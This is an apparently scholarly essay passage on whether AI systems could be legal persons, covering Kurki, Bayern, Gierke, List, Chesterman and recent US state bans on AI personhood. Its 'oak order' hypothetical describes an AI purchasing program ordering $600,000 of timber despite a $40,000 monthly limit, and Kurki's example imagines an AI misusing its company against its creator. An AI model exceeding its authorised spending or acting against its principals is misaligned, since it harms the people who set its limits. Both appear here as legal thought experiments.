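If Mary starts a company called Mary Inc., she controls two sets of rights and duties, each with its own name. Kurki calls each set a legal platform. Mary may lose her house because of a contract she signs as Mary, but the creditors of Mary Inc. normally cannot take it.

Other writers usually ask whether the law should treat an AI as a tool, a representative or a legal person. Kurki thinks this question mixes up two scales, separateness and independence. Separateness is the degree to which the platform that an AI controls is distinct from its owner's. Independence is the degree to which the AI can make legally binding decisions without supervision. A teenager's savings are separate from her father's because his creditors cannot take them, but she is not fully independent because he has some control over how she spends them.

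| Arrangement | Separateness | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| A bank's trading software | None: it trades with the bank's money | None: its trades count as the bank's own |
| An AI as the bank's representative | None or partial | Limited: the bank can escape contracts that exceed the AI's authority |
| A subsidiary run by an AI | Partial: the bank can end the arrangement | Limited or full, depending on whether a board can cancel its trades |
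| A company without members | Total | Full |

In practice, the trading software works mostly without human involvement, buying and selling faster than any human could. But it is not a legal person, because every trade is in the bank's name.

Now suppose the bank creates a subsidiary and lets an AI run it. The subsidiary has its own debts, and the AI makes decisions such as whether to sue a debtor. On the usual definition, Kurki says, the AI would be a legal person. He compares the arrangement to the *peculium*, a fund that a Roman master allowed a slave to manage and do business with. The master was liable to the slave's creditors only up to the fund's value, but he could take it back whenever he liked. The bank can likewise close the subsidiary, so Kurki regards it as an extension of the bank's legal personhood.

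The last case comes from the American legal scholar Shawn Bayern, who argued in 2015 that existing law in the United States might already let an AI control a company that has no members. As Kurki reports the argument, a contract can make an obligation depend on almost anything, such as the temperature or the behaviour of a dog, so it can also depend on the output of an algorithm. The members of an American limited liability company can arrange its management more or less as they please, so a founder can do without a board and sign an agreement that the company will do whatever the algorithm determines. The founder then withdraws. A uniform statute allows such a company to exist without members for up to ninety days, for instance after a sole owner dies, but Bayern thinks the founder can waive this limit.

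Kurki does not vouch for Bayern's reading of American law, but says that if it is correct, the AI would be a legal person. So would a slave who gained permanent control of a company in the same way, though she would be an unusual legal person, since her legal name would be something like "Mary Inc." and she could not marry. The same program could run both the subsidiary and the company without members, and the only difference is that nobody can take the platform away from it in the second case.

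### Groups and their platforms

Kurki counts an ordinary company as a legal person but not the bank's subsidiary, even though the owners of either can close it down. The difference is that a company with many members expresses their collective intentionality, the shared aims and commitments by which several people act as one group. No single member can normally end it, and it can't be reduced to any one of them. A company with one member has no group behind it and is only a further platform for its owner. Gierke reached a similar conclusion about companies with a single owner, but he would have let a court dissolve them. Kurki can leave Mary Inc. in business because a platform does not need a group.

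Kurki uses an idea from the Finnish philosopher Raimo Tuomela to show that a group can have interests of its own. If Mary buys a service from a group of friends, she does not owe each of them a share of the price, because they may not have decided whether to divide the money, invest it in their project or give it to charity. Maitland's example of the Nusquamian debt was similar, but Tuomela's idea helps to explain why the debt belongs to the group. Unlike Gierke, Kurki does not attribute a common will to the group. He says that facts about human beings can explain the group's interests, though these are not simply the private interests of its members.

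The argument works best for partners who run a business together. The shareholders of a large listed company may never meet, and some hold their shares for only a few hours. If such a company has shared aims, they are more likely to be those of its directors and staff.

Kurki's 2023 book describes the wider dispute as one between realism and fictionalism. Realists hold that organised groups exist and act whatever their legal status, and that incorporation, which Kurki calls a "visibility cloak", makes them visible to the law. Fictionalists such as Savigny hold that a corporation is an imaginary entity created by law. Hardly anyone would deny that corporations are fictions in the weaker sense that, like money, they exist only as long as people treat them as existing. The American philosopher John Searle adds that forming a company does not turn anything that already existed into the company.

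Kurki thinks that Searle is describing the platform, which the law can create out of nothing, while the realists are describing a group that has acquired a legal status. Micheler and Chim draw much the same distinction between the company and the organisation. But they accept that a company can be a legal person without an organisation behind it, whereas Kurki says that a one-person company is not a legal person in its own right.

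Realism about corporations is compatible with Solum's placeholder argument. Solum points out that someone can believe corporations are real groups and still think they should have constitutional rights only where their shareholders' rights justify them.

### Claims for a human project

Bayern's company raises a further difficulty for Kurki, who normally holds that only beings of ultimate value can have claims, meaning rights that correspond to somebody else's duty. If the AI has no such value and the company has no members, it is unclear to whom the company's customers owe their money.

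His solution begins with a foundation that exists to preserve an old manuscript. Its board members may not care about the manuscript, but as administrators they have an interest in doing their work without interference, and they pass this interest on to their successors. An AI that did the board's work would have the same interest. That interest would come from the people who thought the manuscript worth saving, and the AI would not need to want anything for itself. If the foundation replaced the AI with a newer one after five years, the old one would lose its claims.

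Kurki extends this to business with the example of a property tycoon who wants to raise the value of his land in a district where nobody will deal with him. He puts money into a company called AI Inc., gives it the purpose of promoting the local economy, leaves an AI in charge and withdraws. Elisabeth then signs a contract with AI Inc. and owes it $5,000. If she pays, the tycoon benefits only as much as any other landowner in the district, so she does not owe the money to him. Kurki concludes that AI Inc. holds the claim, because not paying would directly harm only its goals.

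Kurki then supposes that a programming error makes the AI use its company in a way that harms its creator and everybody else, so that it no longer serves any human project. He says we should still call it a legal person as long as the courts enforce its contracts, because a contractual duty owed to nobody would make little sense, though he adds that the law would probably be making a moral mistake. Calling it a person anyway weakens his account, since the human project was supposed to explain how an AI without value of its own could have claims at all. Savigny could have said that Elisabeth owes the money to a subject the law has imagined. Kurki cannot easily say this, because he denies that the law can make a person out of just anything, such as a sip of coffee, his example in the 2023 book.

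### What must be true of the AI

For Solum, what an AI needs to qualify for legal personhood depends on what the status is for. An AI trustee must be able to cope with the unexpected, treat beneficiaries fairly and make decisions in a lawsuit, and there must be some way to compensate the people it harms, but it does not have to be conscious. An AI that claims rights for its own sake must have ends of its own, which Solum thought required self-consciousness. Kurki similarly distinguishes AIs that have ultimate value from AIs that can merely act, and he cites Solum as one of several writers who judge an AI's fitness for legal roles by its performance.

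Kurki adds that an AI without ultimate value is not a legal person in its own right while its owner can take back the platform it controls, however capable the AI is. Solum did not see ownership as an obstacle. Neither requires an AI to be a group or to have a common will. Kurki's realism explains why a company with many members is a legal person, but the AI he describes qualifies differently, by gaining permanent control of a platform.

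Solum's and Kurki's views give different reasons for the status of Solum's AI trustee. The company that owns the machine has no right to the trust's money. Solum would call the AI a legal person for this limited purpose because it does a trustee's work. Kurki does not discuss the case, but his manuscript example suggests that the AI could hold claims because it carries out the settlor's project, and that it would lose them as soon as another trustee replaced it.

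## Could an AI system be a real entity in Gierke's sense?

Gierke never wrote about machines, so anyone who wants to apply his theory to AI has to build the argument. The simplest version has two premises:

1. The law should recognise as a person anything that wills and acts as a unit.
2. Some AI systems will and act as units.

If some AI systems had wills of their own, Gierke's theory would imply that the law should recognise them as persons. A real entity theorist cannot reply that only human beings have wills, because the theory already attributes wills to companies and churches.

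### Whether an AI system has a will

Christian List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gives careful support to premise 2. List defines an agent as something that has goals, has beliefs or states that work like beliefs, and can act on its surroundings to pursue those goals. He thinks many companies and states meet this definition, because social scientists cannot explain what they do without treating them as agents. During the Cold War, for instance, theorists modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as two players in a game. List argues that if we cannot explain something without assuming that an entity exists, we have a provisional reason to believe it does, as with gravity. His test excludes the pedestrians on a street. It also excludes workers on strike, whom he regards as individuals acting together.

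This is a better argument than Gierke's appeal to language and custom, because it covers organised groups but not crowds. It also applies to machines. List suggests that a group agent is a special case of AI that runs on people instead of electronics. He adds that an AI system can be more independent than a company, since a company acts only when some of its people do, while an AI system may need little or no human input once running.

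If having a will means pursuing goals based on beliefs, premise 2 is plausible. The AI agents of 2026 fit that definition better than the driverless cars List had in mind. But Gierke's common will was more specific. It was a decision that a procedure forms from the partial wills of members.

### A group without members

List acknowledges in a footnote that human beings make up a group agent, whereas they normally only cause an AI system to exist. He thinks this makes the AI harder to explain away. A sceptic can say that a company is nothing over and above its members, but nobody would say the same of an AI and its programmers, or of an adult and her parents.

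That may be right, but it takes the AI outside Gierke's theory. Gierke was explaining how a group of people becomes one body, and his social law governed the members' dealings with each other. A single AI system has no members who could deal with each other in this way. If it has a will, it resembles another individual more than a corporation, and a theory of groups gives no reason for or against treating it as a person.

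An AI system seems closer to Gierke's institution, which carries out a founder's will, than to his corporation, because a developer who gives the system a lasting purpose resembles such a founder. But Gierke's institution still needed people to serve that will, so this comparison also extends his theory beyond anything he wrote.

The legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, also rejects the analogy with corporations, but for a different reason. He says that a corporation's decisions can ultimately be traced to human beings, while an AI system's actions may be opaque even to its makers. This view is closer to the aggregate theory than to Gierke's. One of List's examples counts against it, because it shows that responsibility can be hard to assign in a company too. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred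 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but the courts held no one responsible to a degree that matched the harm.

A legal person does not need human members. Chesterman lists temples in India and a river in New Zealand among existing legal persons. But Gierke's theory does not explain their status either, since a river has no will for the law to recognise.

### Which unit?

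Even if a real entity does not need human members, someone has to specify what counts as a single AI entity. An AI model is a set of trained parameters that thousands of customers may use at once, with each running copy working on its own task. A business usually adds instructions, a memory and access to its accounts, and may have several copies work together.

If the model is the person, it may be negotiating for both the buyer and the seller, and would then be contracting with itself. If each running copy is a person, a copy that owes money may no longer exist when payment is due. Copying would also make it very easy to create new persons. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) warns that if AI systems could vote, one company could create enormous numbers of voters.

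The whole system that a business sets up, including its memory and accounts, is a more stable candidate. The business could replace the underlying model, as a club replaces its members, and the system would continue. But the business decides the system's boundaries and can change them at any time.

A team of AI agents comes closest to Gierke's idea of a real entity. One agent might propose a purchase, others might object, and a rule might combine their outputs into a decision that none of them proposed. List notes that computer scientists who study such teams have mostly looked at how the agents interact, and less at whether the team as a whole becomes an agent. But agents that exist only for the team's task lack the private sphere that each member of Gierke's association kept outside the association's reach.

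Corporations raise a milder version of the problem, since it is unclear whether a parent company and its forty subsidiaries are one unit or forty-one. Company law settles this with a register. A legislature could set up a register of AI systems too, but if registration decided what counted as one system, the law would be creating the unit. This would abandon the real entity theory's central claim that the unit exists before the law recognises it.

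### From agency to personhood

Premise 1 also goes further than Gierke, who did not think the law had to recognise real groups, such as nations, that lacked a legal organisation.

Banaś (2025), in *Ontology of Legal Personhood*, identifies another gap. The old theories treated what a corporation is and what makes something non-human a legal person as a single question. For centuries the two answers rarely diverged, but they do now that rivers, animals and AI systems are candidates for legal personhood. Someone may believe both that companies are real groups and that a legislature can make anything a legal person. So even if companies are real, it does not follow that the law should recognise everything real that acts as a unit.

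List does not accept premise 1. He thinks the law should give AI systems personhood only if doing so serves the interests of those who matter for their own sake, meaning human beings and perhaps some animals. In 2021 he suspected that it would not while the systems had limited autonomy, but thought this could change. His argument for AI agency supports Gierke's account of the agent, but his test for legal status is much closer to Dewey's.

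Other supporters of AI personhood also make a practical argument. According to AI Frontiers, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein think it could be useful to let advanced AI systems own property and make contracts, so that the law can hold them accountable. A court could then threaten to take away money or computing power that a system needs for its goals. This argument doesn't require the system to be conscious or a real entity in Gierke's sense.

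The main practical objection to AI personhood is that it would shield the people behind AI systems from liability. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would be responsible for the damage they cause. Chesterman, citing Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, warns that the maker of a driverless car could then tell an injured pedestrian to seek damages from the car, which owns nothing.

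List replies that a company's legal personhood does not excuse its directors from their own wrongs, and an AI's personhood need not excuse those who design, authorise or operate it. He would also require assets or insurance to back the AI's liability. This answers the objection in principle, but company law does protect shareholders from the company's debts, and Chesterman points out that courts already have to look behind companies used for fraud. Whether an AI person would shield its maker depends on the rules that come with legal personhood.

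Chesterman concludes that most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons, but that none has to and none should for now. He would instead require traceable code, strict duties of oversight and money set aside for harms. List is stricter about high-stakes uses such as medicine. He argues that regulators should allow an autonomous system there only if it can make moral judgements and act on them, with enough knowledge and control to do so, or if its human representatives take full responsibility. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring moral machines is too onerous, because they are technically difficult to build and there are other ways to check an AI's quality.

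### The oak order

A claim that AI fits the real entity theory can mean that the AI is itself a person, that people and AI together form a group person, or that the AI is an organ of an existing company. Each meaning has different consequences when something goes wrong.

Suppose a furniture company lets an AI program spend up to $40,000 a month on timber. One night the program orders $600,000 worth of oak from a supplier who doesn't know about the limit. The supplier cuts the wood to size, the company refuses delivery, and the supplier sues for its loss. The four theories predate such programs but can be extended to this case.

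| Theory | Who pays the supplier | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction | The company, if the manager who set up the program had the power to place the order | The manager acts for the company as a guardian acts for a child, and the program is the manager's instrument |
| Concession | The company, if its charter or a statute makes such orders binding | The company has only the powers and duties that the state has given it |
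| Aggregate | The members, normally out of the common fund | The managers bought the oak on the members' behalf, and the company's name is shorthand for them |
| Real entity | The company | It entrusted timber buying to the program, or to the manager who used it, so the order was its own act |

On the fiction theory, if the budget also limited the manager's legal power, Savigny would let the supplier claim only for what the company had gained, and a company that has refused the oak has gained nothing. The overspending matters less for Gierke. If an organ's competence means the area of business entrusted to it, an order for timber falls within the manager's competence even when it is extravagant.

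American law can reach the usual result without any of these theories. Chesterman explains that the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act validates deals made by software without treating the software as a person. He compares the program to a pen, whose slip binds the writer. The comparison explains why the program owes nothing. But a pen, unlike the program, does not decide how much oak to buy, so the comparison is less helpful in explaining why the company should be bound by a choice that no human made.

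Gierke's idea of an organ fills that gap better than his idea of an agent. For him, an agent was a complete person acting for another, so a program that is not a person could not be one. A bodily organ, such as an eye, does not have to be a person to act for the whole, but the organs of Gierke's associations were people or bodies of people, such as a board. Calling the program an organ therefore means changing the theory to let a company entrust a decision to a machine. Anyone who resists that change can call the program a tool and the manager the organ, and the company is still liable.

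The claim that people and AI form a group person requires less change to Gierke's theory. Perhaps the buyers and the program work so closely together that neither decides alone. An organisation as Micheler and Chim describe it, with its routines and habits, could easily include software. Philosophers have begun to ask what follows. David Storrs-Fox gave a talk titled "Can a Mixed Human-AI Group Agent be Blameworthy?" at the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025). Such a group still has human members, as Gierke's groups did, but the person is the group, and the AI is only part of how it works. In the oak case, the buying department has no money of its own, so the supplier would still claim against the company.

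The supplier does worse if the program is a separate legal person, because the company can then argue that the program exceeded its authority and should be liable for the order. Unless the program has money or insurance, the supplier may win a case against it and collect nothing.

Dewey would ask what each answer leads people to do. If the company has to pay, it will probably build the limit into the program. If the supplier has to bear the loss, suppliers will phone before cutting that much oak. Making the program pay is useful only if the program, or whoever controls its money, will order more carefully next time.

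A similar rule could cover accidents. A referee of List's article suggested that a business could be liable for an AI that acts unreasonably while advancing the business's purposes, much as an employer is liable for its staff. The AI would not need to be a moral agent. List thought the idea worth exploring.

### Laws against AI personhood

American law does not currently recognise AI systems as legal persons, and several states have passed laws against doing so. Idaho was the first. According to LegiScan's *ID H0720* (2022), the governor signed the bill on 31 March 2022 and it took effect on 1 July. The bill had targets besides AI, and *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) recounts that Representative Tammy Nichols warned her colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory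 Measures* (2023) reports that North Dakota's ban followed in April 2023. Utah's took effect on 1 May 2024. Tennessee became the fourth state in 2026, after votes of 26 to 6 in the Senate and 93 to 2 in the House.

AI Frontiers counted such bills in 12 states by September 2026. Oklahoma's House passed one in March by 94 to 2. Its sponsor wanted to stop companies shifting "accidents onto the AI", a worry Chesterman shares. But *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump’s order for states* (Eger, 2026) reported in June that most of the state's AI bills had stalled. A bill on AI personhood was also pending in Ohio, but *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* (Trau, 2026) reported in November that lawmakers were unlikely to pass any AI rules before their December deadline.

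Under Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), a governmental entity may neither "grant" legal personhood to AI nor "recognize" it. A concession theorist would say that the state grants personhood, and Gierke would say that the state recognizes it. The drafters probably had no theory in mind and used both verbs to avoid leaving a loophole, since the ban covers courts as well as the legislature. The definitions in the Utah Code (2024) equate legal personhood with legal rights and obligations, so the statute would not refute a real entity theorist who believed that an AI system has a will.

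Banaś distinguishes two kinds of realist about legal personhood. A strong realist thinks that anything with the right characteristics, such as rationality, is already a legal person. If an AI system had those characteristics, this realist would have to say that Utah's statute was wrong about who is a legal person, even if every court in the state followed it. A weak realist thinks the characteristics give lawmakers a moral reason to grant personhood, so the statute could be unjust and still settle the legal question. Gierke is closer to the weak realist here, since he accepted that personality depends on a legal rule.

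Some bills make claims about what AI is. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Ohio's House Bill 469 would deny that AI systems have consciousness, self-awareness or other "traits of living beings". When asked how he could be sure that AI would never have an inner life, the sponsor replied that human beings bear the image of God. A vote cannot settle this question, and the bill has no provision for revisiting it. Denying that AI is conscious does not conflict much with Gierke's theory, since he never claimed that a group had a separate mind. Denying that it has the traits of living beings comes closer to contradicting him, because he thought groups were alive.

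AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026) describes Tennessee's law as excluding AI from the legal meanings of "human being", "life" and "natural person". Corporations are not natural persons either, so that wording alone would not rule out a legal status like a corporation's for AI.

The Nonhuman Rights Project, a group that litigates for animals, has challenged Utah's law in court. Its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) alleges that the law is vague and unconstitutional. The case was still pending in June 2026.

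None of the four laws addresses companies run by AI systems, according to AI Frontiers, and Idaho's expressly preserves the status of existing corporations. If Bayern is right that a company can exist without members, an AI system might operate through a company as Maitland's clubs did through their trustees. Recent bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would go further and bar AI systems from owning property or holding corporate office. The ban on office would stop a company from formally appointing an AI as one of its organs, though its human directors could still follow the AI's advice on every decision.
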